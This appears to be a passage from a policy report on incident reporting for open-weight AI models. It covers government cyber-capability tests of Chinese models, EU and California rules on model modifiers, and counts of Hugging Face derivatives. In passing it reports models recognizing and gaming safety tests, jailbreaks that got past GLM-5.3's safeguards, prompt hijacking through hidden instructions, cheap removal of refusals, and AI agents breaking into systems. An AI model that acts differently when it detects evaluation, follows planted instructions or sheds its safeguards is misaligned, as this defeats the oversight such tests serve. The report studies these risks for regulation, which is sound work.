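| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
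| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

The Chinese models nearly match American models on the science questions but are far behind on hacking and on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were two months old. On tests CAISI had chosen in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Officials who relied on developers' published scores would have placed the model much closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

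CAISI combined the tests by estimating every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, based on which tasks each model passed. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in all 41 attempts, but the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

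The institutes also gave K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

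The most recent US government result is CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3, which found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic then ran. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a reason to publish an unflattering comparison, but CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

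GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software generated for it, though not as long as the American models.

The developers missing from the reports therefore differ from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the comparison models and have signed the code. Their models are less capable, which should mean fewer sophisticated attacks that a model carries out on its own, but the models also refuse less often, which should mean more misuse. An incident rate measured at OpenAI could be too high or too low for DeepSeek, depending on the kind of incident.

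### Why the tests may understate the danger

These tests measure what a model can do and what it refuses, not how often it causes harm. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. K3's overall hacking estimate is based only on ExploitBench, and the institutes called their results preliminary.

The safeguard results probably understate the risk from downloaded copies. American companies can block dangerous requests with filters on their own servers, and CAISI left these on when it tested the American models' safeguards. A downloaded model has only the refusals built into its weights, and a user can remove those. The House committee estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI did not test any models with their refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower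 bound on misuse.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Tests of American models have the same problem, so it makes all safety scores less reliable without clearly favoring either side.

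### What the developers publish about safety

Some Chinese companies do safety work that a Model Report would describe. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's later results suggest that the delay achieved little. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

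Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

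This approach suits open weights better than filters do, because removing a model's refusals does not restore the missing knowledge. Someone with enough data and computing power could still train it back in. The AI Office could ask Moonshot for the details behind the two scores and for any unpublished results, but it would first need to treat Moonshot as a provider and find someone in Europe to ask.

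## When someone who modifies an open-weight model becomes responsible for it

Most people who download a model such as Qwen or Kimi and train it further don't have to report anything about the result. In the EU, a modifier becomes a provider only after a very large change, which the European Commission measures mainly by training compute. California has no separate rule for modifiers, and the state's law, SB 53, can be read in two ways on when they count as frontier developers.

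### The one-third line

The AI Act recognizes that modifying a general-purpose AI model can create a new one, but it does not say how much modification that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites EU product law, which may treat a product as new after an overhaul that changes its performance, purpose or type.

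These qualities are hard to measure, so the guidelines add an indicative test. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations for further training would have no provider duties, while one that used 2.5 × 10^25 would be a provider.

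The guidelines accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so the one-third threshold is imprecise. An original developer that reports 6 × 10^25 may have used anywhere from 4.2 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25, and a third of that is 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25. Both companies in the example used an amount of compute within that range.

Many developers never publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

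- For a systemic-risk model, the line is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, and this is a third of that figure.

The table shows how much further training a modifier can do on each original model before becoming a provider. The costs assume $2 an hour for a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second.

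| Original model's training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate cost of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^22 | $19,000 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | $560,000 |
| Unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | $56 million |

Larger models can be changed more without anyone having to report it. Someone could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify the model in the last row without becoming a provider. That is nine times the compute at which the EU presumes that a model built from scratch carries systemic risk.

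The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would cover people who modify large models with fairly little new training. This is a good reason to treat equal amounts of data equally, but a weaker reason to treat equal shares of compute as equally risky, since the largest models usually have the most dangerous skills.

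If the developer of the 3 × 10^26 model kept its compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the fallback figure would reduce the threshold for modifiers from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth as much. Modifiers can therefore use more compute before becoming responsible if the developer publishes the figure, or if an outside estimate is too high.

Changes can also add up across companies. Suppose one company adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of training to the 6 × 10^25 model and releases the result, and a second company then adds 1.5 × 10^25 more to that release. Together they have added half of the original training compute, but neither has added more than a third.

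According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had the same one-third threshold, and the final text made clear that it does not apply to the original provider. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights. Someone who has downloaded a copy of the model clearly controls its weights.

### How much compute modifiers use

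Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass through the examples takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. The threshold for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is more than three million times higher.

Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. The House committee estimated the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. At the price in the table, $3,000 buys about 5.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/600 of the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models.

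Some companies do exceed the one-third threshold, though. Anysphere built two versions of Composer, the coding model in its Cursor tool, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model, so the added training used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85 percent of the compute. If the other 15 percent is the base model, the added training used 5.7 times as much compute as the original.

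The absolute totals are less certain. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations if K2 used the same number. K2.5 had further training, so its own total is probably higher. Using 3 × 10^24 as a low estimate:

| Model | Estimated total compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
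|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Composer 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Composer 2.5 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The base model's compute counts here because the guidelines include the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from. If these estimates are right and Anysphere offers Composer in the EU, Anysphere may have turned an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model. The company could contest that by arguing that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, or that Composer is not among the most advanced models. It is unclear whether Anysphere has notified the Commission.

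The biggest modifiers may soon be covered without a modifier rule, because they may train their own models. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI business, using ten times the total compute. Ten times 2 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^26, which would make it a frontier model in California with no dispute about whose compute counts.

### Duties above the line

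A modifier that becomes a provider does not take over everything the original developer had to do. The guidelines limit its paperwork to the modification:

| Duty in the EU | Modified ordinary model | Modified systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | The changes only | The changes only |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | New training data only | New training data only |
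| Representative in the EU, if the modifier is based elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Within two weeks |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |

A company that crosses the threshold must report incidents to the AI Office only if the modified model is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that it is one whenever the original was. The two-week period for notifying the Commission starts when the company knows that it will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it.

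The Commission's FAQ limits a modifier's duties to documenting the modification. A modifier can list new training data separately, but can't assess the risk of a change without testing the whole model. The guidelines don't repeat this limit for systemic-risk duties, so a modifier with those duties will probably have to assess the whole model.

In the guidelines, the AI Office also reads the Act's incident-reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. This weakens the argument that a company outside the code of practice would not have to report a theft that caused no harm. The AI Office's reading applies to Meta and to a modifier that keeps its own version private.

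If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible. The Commission reasons that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider must also report serious incidents involving it, but the provider will seldom hear about an accident with a modified copy on someone else's server.

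Some modified models pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without either company having to report on them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU would presume systemic risk if one company had done all the training. But the original is below 10^25, and the modification used only 22 percent as many operations as the original, which is below the one-third threshold for modifiers. Neither company therefore has to notify the Commission or report incidents. The same thing can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

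Modifiers can also become responsible through the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of someone repurposing a low-risk system for a high-risk use. A company that fine-tunes Qwen to rank job applicants could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system even if it used almost no compute. Its incident reports would go to national authorities, not to the AI Office, which receives reports on systemic-risk models. This reporting will also be delayed, because a 2026 law postponed the rules for uses such as employment and education until December 2, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

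### The exemption for free and open-source models

The Act exempts open-source developers who meet three conditions from its documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

First, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on the same terms, and may include proportionate safety restrictions. A licence that allows only research use or forbids redistribution does not qualify.

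Second, the developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts it as charging if the developer offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it collects personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support is allowed.

Third, the weights, the architecture and the information on how to use the model must be public.

These conditions can be hard to apply, as with Kimi K2.5's licence. Digital Applied reports that products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The guidelines allow licences to require credit but not to limit use above a certain scale, and this term requires credit only above a certain scale.

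The exemption applies to a particular release, so a modifier has to qualify for it separately. Someone who modifies a fully open model past the one-third compute threshold and sells the result as a closed product has all the ordinary duties for the modification, but needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary if they release it openly instead.

The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, whose providers have every duty whatever the licence. Providers of ordinary models do not file incident reports, so the exemption does not reduce the number of reports. But exempt developers do not have to prepare technical documentation, which includes training compute. People who modify their models may therefore have to estimate the original compute or use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22.

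A developer could ask modifiers to report accidents to it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests contract terms such as audit rights, limits on permitted modifications and a duty to supply documentation, but warns that they could cause problems for open-source models. An ordinary open model with such terms might lose its exemption. Systemic-risk models don't have this exemption, so their developers could add a reporting clause to the licence with little legal risk under the Act, though enforcing it against anonymous downloaders would be harder.

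### Two readings of SB 53

SB 53 does not mention people who modify other companies' models. In AGORA's copy, its definition of a frontier model counts compute for the original training run and for later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording does not make clear whether a modifier must add the original developer's compute to its own.

The original training compute arguably counts toward the modifier's total, because the law does not specify who performed the original run and refers to "a preceding foundation model" rather than the developer's own earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, which is consistent with this reading but does not settle whose compute counts.

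The definition of a frontier developer points the other way. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A student who fine-tunes a 2 × 10^26 model on one rented machine has not used 10^26 operations in any normal sense. These examples show how the two readings differ:

| Original developer's compute | Modifier's compute | Modifier is a frontier developer if both count | Modifier is a frontier developer if only its own counts |
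|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^18 | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

If both amounts count, the student in the first row and everyone else who fine-tunes that model and shares the result must publish a transparency report on release and file incident reports with OES. This would be hard to reconcile with the Legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The narrower reading is probably right, although no court has ruled on the question.

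Under the narrower reading, the finished model in the second row would arguably be a frontier model with no frontier developer to report on it. It took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither company exceeded the threshold by itself. The Department of Technology could recommend a clearer definition in its yearly review.

The original developer may still have to report some events involving modified copies if its own model is a frontier model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's deployment of a model, and "deploy" includes making the model available for others to modify. If a modified copy caused a disaster large enough to qualify, it could count as a critical safety incident for the original developer.

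The reporting duty covers smaller events less clearly. It applies to incidents involving a developer's own frontier models, and a copy that somebody else has retrained may no longer count as one of them. The deception category requires a model to deceive its frontier developer. If a company that is not a frontier developer modifies and runs a copy, and the copy deceives that company, the event does not qualify under this category, however dangerous it is.

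### SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that year, directly addressed people who modify models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, as thezvi explained in *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have stayed responsible.

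This line would always have been stricter than the EU's. Every covered model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the EU's line, a third of the original model's compute, was always above 3.3 × 10^25. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the EU's line is 10^26 and California's would have been 3 × 10^25. The bill also let a state agency change the compute figures from 2027, but not the dollar amounts.

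The bill's clause on which fine-tuned copies remained the original developer's responsibility mentioned only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, it left out cheap fine-tuning, which is how most people modify a model. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to consider how others might modify their models, including by removing safeguards.

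SB 1047 would have assigned responsibility more clearly than SB 53 does, but it would not have produced many more reports about downloaded models. Developers would have had to report safety incidents affecting a derivative only if they controlled that derivative. A company that released its weights would have had to plan for misuse of modified copies but not report it.

Newsom's broader objection, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted. A model fine-tuned for a dangerous purpose fits that description well, but SB 53 dropped the rule for fine-tuning.

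### Is one third too high?

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold because it wants companies to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties for every adjustment. Its FAQ says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach it and call the test "primarily forward-looking", because modifiers will probably use more compute over time.

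The main objection is that a modification can greatly alter a model's risk while using far less than a third of the original compute. Removing refusals takes little compute, and training on a few thousand well-chosen examples might teach a model a dangerous skill.

The guidelines partly address this problem because their one-third compute threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a highly capable model could do that. In practice, lawyers and officials give the threshold more weight. The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* summarizes the guidelines in the same way. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*,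 a law firm's guide, describes a new provider as one that crosses the threshold and also materially changes the model's generality or risk. On that reading, a dangerous modification that used little compute would never make the modifier a provider.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. Another approach would compare the model's behavior before and after the change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a framework that uses this comparison to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Either approach would cover modifications that remove a model's refusals. But modifiers would have to run tests to learn whether the rules applied to them, and someone who removes refusals to misuse a model would be unlikely to run the tests or file a report.

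A lower threshold would therefore mostly add reports from careful modifiers. Those reports could still be useful, since a company that fine-tunes a model for its customers is often the first to see it fail. There is a much stronger case for asking that company to report serious accidents than for asking it to document every training run.

The EU does not appear to have changed the rule in 2026. Mayer Brown's July summary of that year's amendments to the AI Act covers new deadlines, a ban on "nudifier" apps and easier terms for mid-sized companies, but nothing on modifiers. The summary gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but both the guidelines and their official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), give the date as July 18, 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical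 experience or technology makes it necessary, but has not set a date.

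## Incidents involving modified open-weight models

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Lyon downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on its own product leaflets and uses it as a customer assistant. The assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and she spends a week in hospital. Serious harm to a person's health is a serious incident under the EU Act. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its developer must report the case, even though it has probably never heard of the pharmacy. The duty falls on the developer because the pharmacy's training is far below the one-third threshold that would make the pharmacy a provider.

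### From harm to report

The AI Office learns about the customer only if someone notices the harm, links it to a model, traces the model to its origin, has a duty to report, and files. The table compares the pharmacy's copy with the same model running on its developer's servers:

| Step | On the developer's servers | On the pharmacy's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The customer, the pharmacy or the developer may notice | The customer or the pharmacy may notice |
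| Link it to a model | The developer can look up the conversation | The pharmacy can, if it kept the conversation |
| Trace the model's origin | The developer knows which version it ran | Depends on what each modifier wrote down |
| Have a duty to report | The developer, which has the evidence | The developer, which has no evidence |
| File | Without undue delay, or within 15 days under the code | Only if somebody tells the developer |

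The pharmacy could easily miss the model's role. Staff may assume the customer misread a leaflet. If the pharmacy deletes conversations after a week, the evidence may be gone before her family complains. The AI Act does not require the pharmacy to keep the conversations unless the assistant is a high-risk system.

OpenAI and Anthropic could give the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins because they had run the agents themselves. If someone else had run an agent on a downloaded model, the AI Office would have needed that person's records.

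California would probably receive no report in either case, because one overdose would rarely be a critical safety incident.

### How many modified models exist

Most people who share open models do so on Hugging Face. A crawl of the site on February 28, 2026 found 2,669,509 public model repositories (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). A repository is a folder of files, and several can hold the same model in different formats, so this is not a count of distinct models.

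Estimates of the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family differ by a factor of almost three. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000.

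Lambert and Brand (2026) used a stricter method in *The ATOM Report*, counting a derivative only if it had more than five downloads and its page named one of about 1,500 original models they track. They also excluded files that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. By this method, Qwen was the base of 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. Spam still distorted their figures for one month in 2024.

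Many models come from individuals rather than companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed download records for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, counting one download per user per day. Models from companies fell from about 70 percent of downloads before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while models from independent users rose from 17 to 39 percent. These figures cover both original models and derivatives. Groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of recent models. An official tracing an incident may therefore find a username but no address for the developer.

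*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search for models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Keywords in several languages produced 17,727 candidate repositories. An AI classifier linked 12,360 of them to the removal of safeguards, but only 3,471 held original uncensored models. The others included compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets. Deleting an original model would leave its copies online. A keyword search misses uncensored models whose makers do not advertise them as such.

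An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. The most downloaded of these was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release by the French company Mistral AI, so the list is not limited to modified models. The two studies counted different things, so they do not show whether the number is growing.

### How often anyone records a model's origin

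Hugging Face model pages have a field for the base model, but uploaders decide whether to fill it in. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that a base model was listed for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6 percent), and training datasets for only 7.1 percent. A separate analysis of 63,000 models, cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), found a base model listed for 30.2 percent.

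The number of derivatives with a recorded parent is a minimum for the number that exist. The 70 percent of models with no recorded parent can't all be counted as derivatives, because many of them are originals.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot. More than half came without a statement of how they were made, for example by fine-tuning or merging. The researchers then trained software to infer this from each model's configuration file and tags. The number of chains they could trace between models rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

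The true gap is probably larger, because the analysis had already excluded models with no label for their main task, about half of all models on the site. People download those models far less often, so they matter less for counting incidents.

Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family links that uploaders had declared across 1.86 million models and found some chains nearly 40 generations long. On average, a parent's model card, the page describing the model, was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

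Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 parent-child links between models and found that in 15 percent of them, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. If a developer added a licence clause asking people who modify its model to report accidents, the licences of some descendants would probably omit it.

Estimates differ on how many models have a card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60 percent have none, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a card, since the shortest one in the second study had 11 characters.

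*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 97,900 models and found a safety risk assessment for only 9.76 percent. Several other fields in the records were empty for every model, which suggests that the compilation method missed some information that developers had published.

Investigators might instead identify a model by testing its behavior. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) is part of a line of research on tracing a model's ancestors this way. It checked its method on models whose makers had declared the parent models, so its results are weaker evidence about a model whose maker wanted to hide its origin.

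### What further training does to safety

The origin matters because a harmful answer may come from a fault in the original model or from something the modifier did, perhaps by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening tools that look for toxic text would not flag such examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which ordinary, general-purpose training data partly removed safeguards. The pharmacy's leaflets are data of this kind, so the pharmacy would have no reason to expect a problem.

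The law firm DLA Piper has seen institutions substantially change a model's capabilities with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Laboratory experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens to the models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They filtered about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, used an AI judge to rate the documentation of those that remained, and chose a varied set by hand from the best-documented ones. Their main study ran 15 public tests, with 12,538 prompts, on derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. It compared each derivative with the version of the original model that the original developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

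They reported that the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 on refusing to help with hacking. But the group of eight included Llama-3.2-1B as it was before that training. This is an ancestor of the safer version, not a derivative of it, and it had the worst scores. The table leaves it out:

| Derivative of Llama | Change in safety score | Change in hacking score |
|---|---|---|
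| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Average of these seven | −3.1 | −0.6 |

A minus sign means the derivative was less safe than the original. Six of the seven became less safe, but the typical loss was about 2 points, and one model accounts for most of the average loss. Vikhr-Instruct became safer on both measures. In the Qwen group, average safety did not fall, and the main change was that the derivatives refused more harmless requests.

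"Abliterated" means that a model's refusals have been removed, so the small change in the table is surprising. The original model may already have answered many of the harmful prompts, leaving little safety to lose. These models are also very small and would be of limited help to a criminal. Han and Takahashi tested two groups of larger models as well, but each group had only five.

The sample deliberately included unsafe models and favored well-documented ones, so its averages don't represent the models on Hugging Face as a whole. The results still show that an official can't assume that a modified model is as safe as its parent, or that it is less safe. To find out what caused the overdose in Lyon, an official would need to identify the parent model, then test both models.

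### Who had to report the attack on South Korean banks?

The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 passed the first two steps because somebody noticed them and linked the attacker's hacking tool to a DeepSeek model.

In the EU, DeepSeek would have to report only if the model was a systemic-risk model on the EU market. V4 Pro may be one. Article 55 does not limit serious incidents to those inside the EU, and theft from bank accounts could count as serious harm to property. But the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents had affected the EU, which suggests that officials would care less about harm confined to South Korea.

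SB 53 would require a report only if DeepSeek had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, a single incident had caused more than $1 billion in losses, and the model had acted without meaningful human oversight. If each bank's losses counted separately, each bank would need to lose more than $1 billion. Money in an account probably counts as property, because AGORA's copy of the law defines property to include intangible property. An attacker who chose the targets and approved each step would arguably have provided meaningful oversight.

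| Who | EU duty to report to the AI Office | California duty to report to OES |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Possibly, if the model carries systemic risk | Very unlikely |
| The hacking tool's maker | None, unless it modified the model beyond the one-third line | None, unless it is a frontier developer |
| The banks | None | None |
| A company hosting the model for the attacker | None | None, unless it is the model's frontier developer |

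If the attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, DeepSeek may have records that identify the account. It would have no such records if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. DeepSeek has also not signed the EU code, so it has not agreed to search the news for incidents.

An attack on a bank in Frankfurt would have produced an official report, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report major cyber incidents to their financial supervisors. The AI Office would not receive that report, so officials would have to compare the supervisors' records with the AI Office's to learn that the same model had appeared in both.

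### Hosts, deployers and the public

The pharmacy may use the model through a host, a company that runs open models on its own servers for paying customers. Hosts can see much of what the developer of a downloaded model cannot. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for how much text the ten most used open models had processed. These figures show that usage records exist, though counting text is far from detecting harm.

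Operators of sites that only distribute model files know less about how people use the models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5 percent). A flag warns visitors to a model's page but gives governments no information about how people later use the model.

Neither law requires a host to report incidents involving another company's model. In California, a host or deployer can use the public form on Cal OES's confidential portal. The four items that SB 53 requires on the form do not include the name of the model or its parent model, although OES could ask for more. The person filing must also explain why the event qualifies, but a customer who was given the wrong dose is unlikely to know whether the model behind the assistant took more than 10^26 operations to train.

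CalMatters (2025) described the public channel as a way to report "catastrophic risk incidents", which would probably discourage anyone with a smaller problem.

The EU will eventually collect more incident reports from companies that build products. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and companies using those systems will have to tell both the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they identify. For example, an employer whose hiring tool rejected every applicant over 50 would have to report the breach of fundamental-rights law.

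These duties do not apply until December 2027 for hiring tools and, according to Xinhua, August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, someone will have to connect reports from different countries about different products that share a parent model.

### The case against new duties for small modifiers

Supporters of open release argue that it makes faults easier to find. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says that openness about a model's design, training and testing supports regulatory review and public accountability. If an open model gives a dangerous answer, a university lab can load the same version and ask the same question again. With a closed model, outside researchers depend on the developer for access, and the developer may have replaced that version by then.

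Open models also help defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyze the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report.

These are real advantages, but inspecting a model shows what it might do and doesn't replace a report of what it did. Openness has also declined. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025.

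A second argument is that most derivatives are harmless or hardly used. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54. People usually make these conversions to save memory, not to change what the model does. The AI Wire also reports that 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Further training can also make a model safer, as it did with Vikhr-Instruct.

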